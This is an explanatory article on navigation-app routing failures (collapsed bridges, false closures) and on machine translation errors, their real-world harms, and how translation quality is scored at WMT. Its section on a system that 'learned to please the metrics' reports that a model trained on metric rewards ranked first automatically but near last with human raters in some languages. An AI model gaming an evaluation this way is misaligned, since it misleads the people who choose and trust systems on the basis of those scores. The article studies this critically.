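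A later study used the same database and language restriction to look at disruption to traffic and residents. It found ninety incidents between 2010 and 2023, according to *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an article from the Swiss National Science Foundation. Half of the disruptions were traffic jams, and a third involved heavy vehicles passing through, often on unsuitable roads. Some disruptions happen even when the map data is correct. When holiday traffic backs up on the A13 near San Bernardino in Switzerland, the route through the villages beside it is faster, but the software doesn't account for the effect on the people who live there.

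### Missing bridges

A collapsed bridge corresponds to the last row of the route example. If the map still includes the bridge, its travel time is listed as a minute or less, and the route looks normal.

Philip Paxson drowned in September 2022 when he drove off a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina. The bridge had fallen nine years earlier and nobody had rebuilt it. State troopers found no barriers or warning signs there. His family sued Google in September 2023, alleging that Google Maps had directed him over the bridge and that local people had told the company about the collapse years before. According to the complaint, Google acknowledged one resident's correction in a November 2020 email. The family also sued companies that it held responsible for the bridge and the surrounding land. Google expressed its sympathy and said that it aimed to provide accurate routes and was reviewing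 the lawsuit.

In November 2024, three men died in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh when their car fell from a bridge that floods had partly washed away. Police opened a case against state road engineers and an unnamed Google Maps official. Google said it was cooperating with the investigation.

The accusations in the lawsuit and the police case are not findings that the app caused the deaths. Both cases also involve people responsible for the road. A solid barrier would have stopped drivers whatever map they used, while a corrected map protects only its users. But if the Hickory complaint is right about the email, Google had the missing information and failed to act on it.

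### False closures

A false closure causes the opposite error by removing a good road from the graph. If the map in the route example wrongly shows the main road between B and D as closed, the only path left goes through C. The app then recommends that path even if the map correctly records the surface and the 44-minute travel time.

Google Maps falsely showed motorways as closed across Germany on Ascension Day, a public holiday, in May 2025. CarSifu's *Google Maps causes 'chaos' in Germany by falsely reporting motorways closed*, drawing on the news agency dpa, reports that the closures appeared around Hamburg, Berlin, Frankfurt and other large cities, and that police in several places could not confirm them. The fault lasted about two hours, according to TechSpot's *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed*. Apple Maps and Google-owned Waze showed traffic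 moving freely.

In March 2026, Google Maps showed the A3 motorway as closed between Niedernhausen and Wiesbaden during a Tuesday morning rush hour. Drivers left the motorway, and queues formed at the exits and on nearby roads. According to the Croatian newspaper Večernji list, police confirmed that the A3 had been open throughout and linked the error to Google's traffic service. Google said it would investigate.

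The longest of the three failures lasted from a Friday to a Monday in September 2026. Google Maps sent drivers off Scotland's A9 between Dunkeld and Pitlochry and onto the U163, a single-track road without passing places, according to Clubic, a French technology site relaying the BBC's reporting. Motorhomes, a large coach and a car towing a boat met oncoming traffic and had to reverse. Some drivers pulled into fields, according to the Slovenian site 24ur. One resident's trip took about 45 minutes instead of the usual ten, and villagers feared that an ambulance could not get through. Transport Scotland, the national transport agency, posted on X that the A9 was open and warned drivers that the suggested alternative was unsuitable.

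These failures do so much damage because every driver gets directions from the same record. Suppose 1,000 drivers an hour pass a junction and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly turning off. A country lane can absorb the ten or so who do. If all 1,000 instead rely on one closure record that is wrong 1% of the time, the error rate per driver is still 1%, but on average nobody turns off in 99 hours out of 100 and everybody does in the other. Congestion doesn't correct the mistake, because the main road is no longer in the routing graph and the software can't send drivers back to it, even when live speeds show the lane slowing down.

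After the German failure, Google told the website Ars Technica that it had investigated a technical issue that temporarily showed inaccurate closures. It gave almost the same explanation for the A9 sixteen months later. Google did not identify the faulty source in either case or say how the error got past its checks.

Some other cases suggest that a partial restriction can be wrongly recorded as a full closure. Google Maps reported a closure on Italy's Brenner motorway between Bolzano and Trento, but the operator said that maintenance had only narrowed the carriageway, according to the news agency 9colonne. Roadworks were also under way near Perth when Google Maps wrongly showed another part of the A9 as closed. A local councillor told The Courier that the council and residents reported the error repeatedly, and that each time the map showed the road as open, then went back to showing it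 as closed within a couple of days. Another data source may have kept overwriting the correction, but Google did not confirm a cause.

Better links with road authorities might help, though errors can still occur. Transport Scotland told an A9 campaigner that it has no direct relationship with navigation companies such as Google and sends them no data. In 2021, Oxfordshire County Council submitted details of new traffic restrictions in Oxford to a Google system, and dozens of open roads then appeared closed on Google Maps and TomTom, according to BBC News' *Oxford Low Traffic Neighbourhoods* (2021).

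## How machine translation produces fluent errors

A translation program with too little information about a sentence still returns a normal-looking sentence, just as a routing program whose map still shows a collapsed bridge returns a normal-looking route. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Nigerian Fulfulde, a West African language. The original sentence was about the measures commonly used to quantify mortality, but Google's Gemini returned "Many tricks are being used to inflate the death toll."

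The English is fluent, so a reader who knows no Fulfulde has no reason to doubt it. According to WMT (2025), the main annual conference on machine translation, such output can be seriously misleading even when the translations around it seem perfect.

### Writing one token at a time

Translation systems work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A dedicated translation network first converts each token of the source text into a list of numbers, then writes the translation from beginning to end. A large language model (LLM) such as GPT or Gemini receives the source text in its prompt and continues from there. Either way, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, usually among the most probable, and the network repeats the calculation with that token added. The probability of a whole translation *y* of a source text *x*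 is the product of these steps:

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Π *P*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*)

Each step therefore depends on the source and on the part of the translation already written. For example, the German instruction "Nehmen Sie die Tabletten nicht mit Milch ein" means "Do not take the tablets with milk". Based on the English alone, "Do not take the tablets with" could be followed by "food", "alcohol" or "milk", so the source is needed to determine which is correct.

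Suppose a system is translating a doctor's instruction not to take tablets with milk, and English usage makes "alcohol" four times as likely as "milk" at the end of the sentence. The German word for milk is common in the training data, so when the source is German, the evidence from it might favour "milk" by 1,000 to 1, and "milk" would be 250 times as likely overall. In a language whose word for milk appeared only a few times in the training data, the source evidence might favour "milk" by just 2 to 1, and "alcohol" would be twice as likely. These ratios are invented, and a real network does not keep the two kinds of evidence separate, but the resulting error is typical. "Do not take the tablets with alcohol" is fluent English and sensible advice, but it is not what the doctor said.

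When a translation model produces a wrong token, that token becomes part of the context for the next ones, so the rest of the sentence tends to fit the mistake. No step compares the finished translation with the source. A user can ask an LLM to check its translation, but the model's weakness in the source language affects the check too.

### The main types of error

Some words are ambiguous without context. In a standard health questionnaire, the heading "Self-care" refers to washing and dressing. *Benchmarking AI-Powered Translation of the EQ-5D-5L Patient-Reported Outcome Measure Using Automated Metrics* found that AI services frequently translated it literally, in one French version as "self-administered medical care". The services often correctly translated the line below it, which mentions washing and dressing. A two-word heading gives the network very little context if it does not use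 the text that follows.

The source may also leave out information the target language requires. Turkish "o" means he, she or it, so "o bir doktor" does not specify the doctor's gender. English needs a pronoun, and the network tends to supply the one that appears more often with "doctor" in its training data. Automatic quality checks may not catch this. Earlier research suggests that they can be biased too, according to the paper on *GAMBIT+*, a test set of ambiguous job titles, in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025).

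Negation often depends on one short word. In the German example, "nicht" is the fifth word, but the English translation has to begin with "Do not". If the network gives "nicht" too little weight, it starts with "Take" and produces an equally fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Bansal and colleagues found a Lingala sentence in which Pakistan said it would not evacuate its citizens from China. In Gemini's version, Pakistan planned to launch a person into space with China. A wrong verb can also reverse the meaning. In a translation from Kanuri, Turkey was sending ventilators to Spain when it had seized them.

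The surrounding words help even less with numbers, because "take 5 ml" and "take 15 ml" are equally good English. Languages also write numbers differently. German "1.500" is 1,500 in English, and Chinese "3.5万" is 35,000 because 万 means ten thousand. *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* warns that errors in a measurement or in the side a finding is on can change how a patient understands the result, and recommends that a radiologist review every translation.

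Machine translation can mistranslate names, including brand names, when they look like ordinary words or are rare in the training data. The Japan Times (2023) reports that translation apps turned names in US asylum papers into months of the year. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Chinese translation of a warning about the blood thinner Coumadin said the patient's "soybean level" was too high. This may be because the Chinese name for coumarins, the drug's chemical family, contains the character for "bean".

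Specialist terms are often rarer than similar everyday words. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, list a case in which a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, became a "test tube". In Gemini's translations from Fulfulde, "frog" replaced "fever" in several sentences, so the error was systematic. Medical abbreviations are another weak point. In Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, professional translators judged errors involving abbreviations to be potentially harmful.

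The network may also confuse one variety of a language with another. When asked for Kurmanji, GPT-5.4 and Gemini returned Sorani, the other main variety of Kurdish. The two are usually written in different alphabets, so many Kurmanji readers could not read the output. Careless spelling in the source text can also change its meaning before translation begins. "Hablé con el médico" is Spanish for "I talked to the doctor", but without the accents, which people often omit when typing on a phone, it means "Talk to the doctor".

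Translation systems sometimes produce hallucinations, which *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) defines as fluent output that is partly or entirely unrelated to the source. GPT-4o translated a Fulfulde phrase meaning "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." A Kanuri sentence about face masks in Panama became one about the Panama Papers and tax evasion, apparently because the model had recognised only the country's name. Bansal and colleagues found that nearly all the output for short medical conversations in Dinka and Kanuri could be invented. Many hallucinations had religious themes, probably because Bible translations make up much of the translated text that exists in many small languages.

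### The gap between languages

In May and June 2026, Bansal and colleagues used Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and five LLMs to translate 2,100 sentences about the COVID-19 pandemic between English and 36 languages and language varieties. They counted a system as usable if it passed minimum scores on two automatic measures that compare its output with a human translation.

All nine of the most widely used languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Swahili, had a usable system for translation to and from English. The results were much worse for the 19 languages and varieties that the aid organisation Translators without Borders had prioritised. About half had a usable system for translation into English, but only Khmer and Lingala had one for translation from English, which health authorities need when they warn the public.

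Bilingual raters also read a small sample of the translations into English. An error is critical here if it makes the sentence incomprehensible or dangerously misleading.

| Source language | System | Critical errors | Usable sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Gemini | 0–2.4% | 97.6–100% |
| Hindi | Microsoft | 0–2.4% | 95.2–100% |
| Tigrinya (Eritrea) | Gemini | 6.6% | 85.1% |
| Tigrinya (Eritrea) | Microsoft | 11.3% | 65.5% |
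| Lingala | Gemini | 7.1% | 81.0% |
| Lingala | Microsoft | 7.1% | 75.6% |
| Dinka | Gemini | 38.1–59.5% | 19.1–33.3% |

The ranges show how much individual raters disagreed about the same sentences. The percentages differ by multiples of about 2.4 points, so each Hindi and Dinka rater probably judged only 42 sentences, but the difference between the two languages is far too large to be sampling error.

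The automatic scores may somewhat exaggerate the gap. Some scores for large languages were so high that the models may have been trained on the test sentences, which have been public since 2020. Two of the LLMs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, are their makers' smaller models, and larger ones might do better.

In 2020, more than half of the languages in the test set had no commercial translation system, and now nearly all of them have at least one. Quality has improved less steadily. Google's score for translating Somali into English, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 57.5 in 2023 to 37.1 in 2025, then rose to 59.4 in 2026. An aid agency that tested the service in 2023 and still relied on it in 2025 would have been using a much worse system.

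Dedicated systems mostly beat LLMs on the priority languages, but another recent comparison had the opposite result. *OpenWHO*, a paper by Merx, Suominen and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the dedicated model NLLB on health texts in small languages. The two findings are compatible because NLLB is a free-to-download model from 2022, and a newer LLM can outperform it but still trail Google's current service.

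### Hospital discharge instructions

A mistake in a hospital's written discharge instructions can lead to a wrong dose or a missed warning sign. In 2019 and early 2020, Taira and colleagues ran Google Translate on 20 common emergency department instructions in seven languages. Twenty bilingual volunteers with no medical background explained in English what each translation meant. The translations kept the original meaning in 82.5% of the 400 judgements, ranging from 94% for Spanish to 55% for Armenian. In one Armenian instruction for treating pain, "ibuprofen" became "anti-tank missile". Only two people judged the Armenian versions, so the 55% is a rough figure.

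In a stricter test, Martos and colleagues took 34 sets of real instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital, divided them into 148 sections, and had both Microsoft's Azure AI Translator and professional translators translate them. Other professional translators scored each section without knowing whether a person or the machine had translated it. The table shows the share of sections with at least one error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

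| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole documents, machine | Whole documents, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the machine was no worse than the professionals on this measure. The difference between 24% and 12% of whole documents is four documents, which could easily be chance. In Somali, almost every machine-translated document contained a clinically important error. More than half of the professionals' Chinese documents also contained such an error.

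The hospital had chosen a dedicated translator partly because its staff feared that an LLM would hallucinate. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) tested an LLM, GPT-4o, on 20 texts from another children's hospital. Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. For overall quality in Armenian, GPT-4o scored 2.4 and professional translators scored 3.6. GPT-4o also did poorly in Somali, but in Bengali it scored 3.6 against the professionals' 3.5.

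The amount of text available in a language doesn't fully explain these results. Bengali did well, although researchers often class it as underrepresented online, while Chinese, which has an enormous supply of text, trailed Spanish in both studies. Grammatical differences between English and Chinese may be part of the reason. The review *Beyond translation* cites more favourable results for Chinese from Kong and colleagues (2025), who found that over 90% of sentences in both Spanish and Chinese were free of errors that could affect understanding. For Russian, the figures were about 89% with GPT-4 and 80% with Google Translate.

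LLMs do not seem to be more dangerous than dedicated translation tools in this setting. Wu and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional translators reviewed the output and found potentially harmful wording from Copilot and Google Translate but none from ChatGPT-4. The study used only four sets of instructions and one reviewer per language, so the absence of harmful errors from ChatGPT-4 is weak evidence that it rarely makes them.

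These hospital studies used systems from 2024 or earlier, but in mid-2026 Bansal and colleagues still found no usable system for translating English into Somali.

### Police and asylum cases

In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a federal court in Kansas excluded drugs that a state trooper had found in a car after using Google Translate to ask the driver for permission to search it. Google Translate rendered "Can I search the car?" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which means "Can I look for the car?" The court ruled that the driver had not validly consented.

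In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. They released him some hours later, *Haaretz* reported. An officer who read Arabic could have prevented the arrest by looking at the post.

The evidence from asylum cases is weaker. Most of it comes from Respond Crisis Translation, a network of human translators that has worked on more than 13,000 asylum applications. Its *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions* describes an Afghan woman whose application the US authorities rejected after a translation program changed every "I" in her sworn statement to "we". The organisation claims that the error caused the rejection, but this is not a court finding. The error may well have mattered, because a statement in the plural could easily seem to contradict what an applicant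 says in person.

Another client described abuse by "mi jefe". The phrase means "my boss", but some Spanish speakers use it for their father. A literal translation turns domestic violence into workplace abuse, which could change the legal basis of the claim.

Nobody has counted how often this happens. In Context's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases*, the founder of Respond Crisis Translation said one of its translators estimated that 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on had problems due to machine translation. An organisation that people call when a translation has gone wrong will see a higher share of bad translations than the asylum system as a whole. It also has an interest in the use of human translators, though that doesn't make its accounts false. Techdirt's *How Refugee Applications Are Being Lost In (Machine) Translation* (2023) reports similar concerns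 from the Refugee Translation Project in New York about regional expressions and cultural blind spots.

These cases differ from the hospital ones in who reads the translation. An asylum officer usually reads English, which the systems write most fluently, and so sees few signs of error. The Somali translations in the Seattle study were clumsy, averaging 2.1 out of 5 for fluency, so a Somali parent is more likely to notice that something is wrong, though she still can't tell what the doctor meant.

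### Machine translations as training data

Developers train translation systems and LLMs on text from the web, and for a small language, its Wikipedia edition may be one of the largest sources. If volunteers fill that edition with uncorrected machine translations, the next system learns from the previous one's mistakes. A mistranslation that a program has put into fifty new articles can outnumber a word that appears in only ten genuine sentences, and the next system then learns the error as normal usage.

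The first half of this loop is well supported. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their Wikipedia editions were uncorrected machine translations. In the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, the magazine estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated passages. These estimates describe only the pages, and it is still unclear how much worse training on them has made later translations.

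Larger Wikipedia editions have the problem too, but they have more people to check articles in ways that an edition with a handful of active volunteers can't. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors restricted several contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI. Some of their translations swapped sources or added unsourced sentences, and others contained paragraphs based on unrelated material.

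### When no interpreter is available

For common languages and ordinary texts, current systems can match and sometimes beat professional translators. In another study from the WMT proceedings, Kayano and Sugawara had experts and users compare translations of investor documents from 33 listed companies. LLMs given instructions about the text's purpose consistently outperformed the companies' official human translations. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, two physicians and two medical interpreters judged Claude Sonnet 3.5's Spanish translations of 100 real instructions to be accurate.

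LLMs have also done well at translating live conversation. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* covered 2,450 doctor-patient exchanges in 20 consultations, and ChatGPT's median scores were at the top of the scale.

Most patients can't get a professional translation, although comparisons of machines with professionals assume they can. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. Martos and colleagues note that written translations commonly take several days, by which time the patient has gone home with instructions in English. US rules require a qualified human to review machine translations of medical documents when accuracy is essential, so a hospital without a translator on duty may comply by giving patients no translation.

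Correcting a machine translation is usually quicker than translating from scratch. In the study by Brewster and colleagues, professionals took an average of 7.1 minutes to correct GPT-4o's draft and 16.8 minutes to translate the same kind of text themselves. Raters scored the corrected drafts at least as high as the professional translations for overall quality in all six languages. Editing saved little time in Armenian (11.2 minutes against 13.0) because the drafts needed so much work. Somali editors took only 3.9 minutes despite poor drafts, but they may have left mistakes in, since linguists rated their versions below the professional translations for accuracy and fluency.

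If nobody can review a machine translation, the best choice depends on the language. An unreviewed Spanish translation is probably much better for a Spanish-speaking patient than a page of English, but a Somali one could send a parent home with wrong instructions. Taira and colleagues recommend giving the patient the English text and having an interpreter explain it by phone, then asking the patient to repeat the instructions in their own words. Most US hospitals already have telephone interpreters, but in an epidemic, an aid worker who speaks no Dinka may have neither an interpreter nor a usable translation system. Bansal and colleagues suggest using a more widely spoken regional language in such situations, though this leaves out everyone who doesn't speak it.

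## How translation quality is scored

A sentence can have dozens of correct translations, while a recording normally has only one correct transcript. A translation that differs from the reference translation may therefore contain a mistake or just be worded differently. Researchers score translations with software, which is cheap, or with bilingual raters, who are slow, expensive and often disagree.

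### Counting shared word sequences

BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM published in 2002, was the standard measure for many years. It checks how many of a translation's word sequences also occur in a human reference translation. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, the software calculates the share that also occur in the reference, *p*₁ to *p*₄. A repeated sequence counts only as often as the reference contains it. The score is then

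BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for short translations. Without it, a system could score well by producing only the few words most likely to be correct. BP equals 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* is the length of the translation. Researchers usually multiply the BLEU score by 100.

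Suppose the reference is "Give the child 5 ml of the medicine twice a day after meals." If the full stop counts as a word, two possible translations score as follows.

| Translation | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the child 15 ml of the medicine twice a day after meals. | 13/14 | 11/13 | 9/12 | 7/11 | 78 |
| Give your child 5 ml of this medicine two times a day after food. | 10/15 | 5/14 | 3/13 | 1/12 | 26 |

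The first translation triples the dose and scores 78. The second is correct and scores 26.

BLEU was designed for whole test sets, where it pools counts from many sentences and an unlucky choice of synonyms matters less. Pooling doesn't increase the penalty for the wrong dose. A related measure, chrF, compares sequences of characters, and the overdose lowers its score even less because the error adds only one character to a 48-character sentence. A variant called chrF++ also counts single words and word pairs.

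### Metrics that learn from human ratings

COMET, which Rei, Stewart and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares meanings instead of spellings. A multilingual language model converts the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers, *s*, *h* and *r*, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. A smaller network then receives the combination

[*h*; *r*; *h* ⊙ *s*; *h* ⊙ *r*; |*h* − *s*|; |*h* − *r*|]

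and turns it into a single score. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and the last two terms are the sizes of the differences between them. During training, the developers adjust the networks until the scores come as close as possible to the ratings that people gave the same translations.

COMET can recognise "two times a day" as equivalent to "twice a day", but it can also treat "15 ml" as similar to "5 ml". In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) found that COMET was not sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names.

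Other metrics don't need a reference translation. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, scores the translation against the source alone. GEMBA prompts an LLM to find the errors and give a score out of 100.

### Marking errors by hand

With Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error in a translation and assign it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A formula then adds up the penalties. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proposes a penalty of 1 point for most minor errors and 5 for most major ones. A wrong dose is one major error and would add 5 points, so a translation with only that error would score better than one with six clumsy but harmless phrases, which would add 6.

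In Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters mark each error as minor or major without assigning it a category, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. A rater who notices the danger can give the passage with the overdose 10 instead of 95, but over 100 passages that lowers the system's average by only 0.85 points. Dangerous errors need a separate count, such as the critical error rates that Bansal and colleagues reported for the pandemic sentences.

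### The human parity dispute of 2018

In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Their paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored the sentences one at a time.

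Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) repeated the comparison with professional translators in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* When judging which version of a single sentence better conveyed the meaning, the translators chose the machine's 50% of the time and the human's 41%, a difference that could be chance. When judging whole documents, they chose the human version 52% of the time and the machine's 37%. Readers need the whole document to notice that a person's name changes halfway through or that a pronoun refers to the wrong person. The translators also found the human versions more fluent in both settings, and their preference was stronger for documents.

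Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that about half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and to keep some of the original's structure, which makes it easier to translate back. Human translations were better than machine translations on the sentences originally written in Chinese. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at telling human and machine translations apart.

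Microsoft's system matched human translators on the test used, which was progress. The rebuttals showed that the test was too easy to support a general claim that the system translates as well as humans.

### Harder texts at WMT25

The translation test at WMT25, the 2025 machine translation conference, avoided the main faults of the 2018 test. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that every source text was originally written in the source language and that raters saw passages in the context of their documents. Most raters were professional translators, linguists or experienced annotators. Participants submitted 36 of the 60 systems, and the organisers added the other 24, mostly LLMs. The task covered 30 language pairs, about half of which had human ratings.

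The organisers also deliberately chose difficult texts. They used a model trained to predict translation quality from the source text alone to estimate the difficulty of each paragraph, then averaged the estimates for each document. They kept the most difficult documents and removed any that were garbled. They did this for news, social media posts and speech, but had too few literary texts to choose from. For the human ratings, they then picked the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most.

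The scores therefore describe performance on unusually difficult passages, and everyday text would probably score higher. Literary texts got the highest scores, perhaps partly because they were not selected for difficulty. Speech was the hardest, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts with recognition errors. In English to Estonian, the best system scored 96.8 on literary text and 71.0 on speech.

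Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, or statistically tied for best, in 14 of the 16 language pairs with human ratings. Professional agencies supplied translations for 15 of the 16 pairs, and these were in the top group in only six. In nine of Gemini's 14 pairs, its translations were rated as high as the agency's or higher. Kocmi and colleagues count ten, apparently because they include Italian, which had no agency translation.

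This is much stronger evidence of progress than the 2018 result, because the texts were harder and the conditions stricter. But it doesn't show that Gemini translates better than a good translator with enough time. The agency translations may not have gone through the checking that a sworn or published translation gets. They scored 70.5 in English to Russian, against 83.4 for Gemini, but 87.5 in Icelandic, against 77.6 for Gemini.

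### A system that learned to please the metrics

Before the human ratings, the organisers ranked all the systems automatically. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, describe how they combined five scores for most pairs. Two came from LLM judges and three from trained metrics (MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi). For each metric, they converted a system's score *x* to

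*z* = (*x* − median) / (best score − 25th percentile)

and then averaged the five *z* values. Measuring the spread from the 25th percentile upwards keeps one terrible system from squeezing all the others together at the top of the scale.

Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. The table compares its scores from human raters with those of Gemini and the agencies for some translations from English. The ranks include the agency's version as a competitor, and a range of ranks means the system was statistically tied with others.

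| Target language | Agency | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Shy-hunyuan-MT's rank with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 80.2 | 2 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | 88.2 | 2–4 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 | 5 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 79.9 | 8–12 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 3.2 | 11–16 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 1.7 | 19 |

The difference probably comes from how the developers trained the system. They rewarded it for translations that scored well on a larger version of XCOMET and on GEMBA, and the automatic ranking used close relatives of both. This training improves translations where the metric measures quality accurately, but it also teaches the system the metric's errors. Other systems that used metrics in training, or to choose among several drafts, also dropped in the ranking when people rated them.

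When asked to translate into Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead. CometKiwi doesn't take the target language into account, and it gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 0.658 and Gemini 0.552. The prompt for the LLM judges named the target language, and the GPT-4.1 judge gave Gemini 84.5 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0. The three trained metrics outweighed the two judges in the combined ranking.

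The organisers used only chrF++ for Bhojpuri and for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, because nobody had established whether the newer metrics work in these languages. chrF++ is crude, but in Bhojpuri it ranked Gemini first and Shy-hunyuan-MT well down the list, much as the raters did.

Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system in many languages. It has only 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and it was the best of the small, openly available systems in ten language pairs. Someone choosing a small system for Czech or Russian could have relied on the automatic ranking without much harm, but for Egyptian Arabic they would have ended up with one whose output the raters considered almost worthless.

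The organisers also used the automatic ranking to choose which systems people would rate. For each language pair, they took the eight best small open systems and filled the remaining places, usually up to 18, with the next best of any kind. A system that the metrics underrated could therefore be left out of the human evaluation that would have corrected its score.

### How far the raters agree

Human ratings also contain errors. For most language pairs in WMT25, each rater also completed a shared control task. The organisers used it to calculate how closely the raters' scores correlated, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. Averaging hundreds of ratings per system removes much of this noise, but small differences in the Chinese ranking still deserve little weight.

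For Maasai, the correlation was 0.17, and the agency's translation scored 9.6 out of 100, slightly below Gemini's 9.8. Either the agency's translation was very bad or the ratings were very unreliable, so the near-tie can't show that Gemini matches a competent Maasai translator. Some scores were low because systems often wrote Swahili instead of Maasai.

A translation researcher rechecked 40 documents translated from English to Serbian and found that raters had left non-existent words unmarked and marked correct passages as errors. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic script, and the task asked for Cyrillic. Some raters marked every word of a Latin-script translation as wrong, but their scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90.

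The researcher's own scores for the same documents kept the same leading group but changed the order within it. GPT-4.1 went from first to fourth, behind Gemini, the agency and Shy-hunyuan-MT, and Claude 4's score fell from 85.9 to 63.2. One person's judgement is not necessarily better than that of the four official raters.

### Tests of particular weaknesses

WMT25 also included six test suites, each a collection of texts that targets one kind of problem. They are more useful than the main ranking for finding systematic failures.

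One test suite used Reddit posts with misspellings, missing vowels and improvised abbreviations. For English to Russian, Gemini was first in the main human ranking but 13th on these posts, and a system called Wenyiil fell from third to 30th. Some of the change in rank may come from the metric used to score the suite, CometKiwi, which sometimes gave a higher score to a system that copied a word like "mooooorreeee" than to one that translated it.

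Researchers tested how well systems translate specialist terms from English to Icelandic, using European legal texts and passages about football, basketball, chess, gymnastics and golf. Current systems had considerable trouble with the 971 uses of specialist terms in the sports passages. A commercial service that the organisers call ONLINE-G did best on the legal terms, although it had scored too low in the automatic ranking to reach the human raters. The 2026 conference programme, on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, lists a paper on a separate terminology task whose main conclusion is its title, "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them".

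The gender suite used 1,000 Amazon product reviews. Russian and Serbian often mark the speaker's gender on the verb, so "I bought" has a masculine and a feminine form, and an English review usually doesn't show which is right. Scores ranged from −100 if every review was translated as feminine to 100 if every review was translated as masculine. Most systems favored the masculine and none favored the feminine. Seven systems per language scored within 10 points of zero, but even these tended to use different genders for different types of product.

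Another test suite covered 55 kinds of linguistic difficulty between English and Russian, similar to the exercises universities give trainee translators. The best systems had improved markedly and often rephrased sentences naturally instead of translating word for word. They still made beginners' mistakes, such as keeping the English word order or translating a fixed phrase literally.

### What changed at WMT26

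For the next conference, held in October 2026, Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced new target languages, including Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian, and source texts with instructions on how to translate them. The findings paper describes its human evaluation as "contrastive". *Contrastive ESA* (2026) proposes a version of ESA in which people evaluate several translations at once. Comparing translations side by side should make it easier to notice when one gives a different dose.

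Older tests have become too easy for the best systems. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from the AI company Cohere, calls the earlier test set WMT24++ mostly "solved" and much easier than the WMT26 texts. It also reports that XCOMET and MetricX, two of the three trained metrics in the 2025 ranking, no longer correlate well with human ratings. Cohere instead had an LLM, GPT-5.6 Sol, score meaning and fluency separately, without a reference translation.

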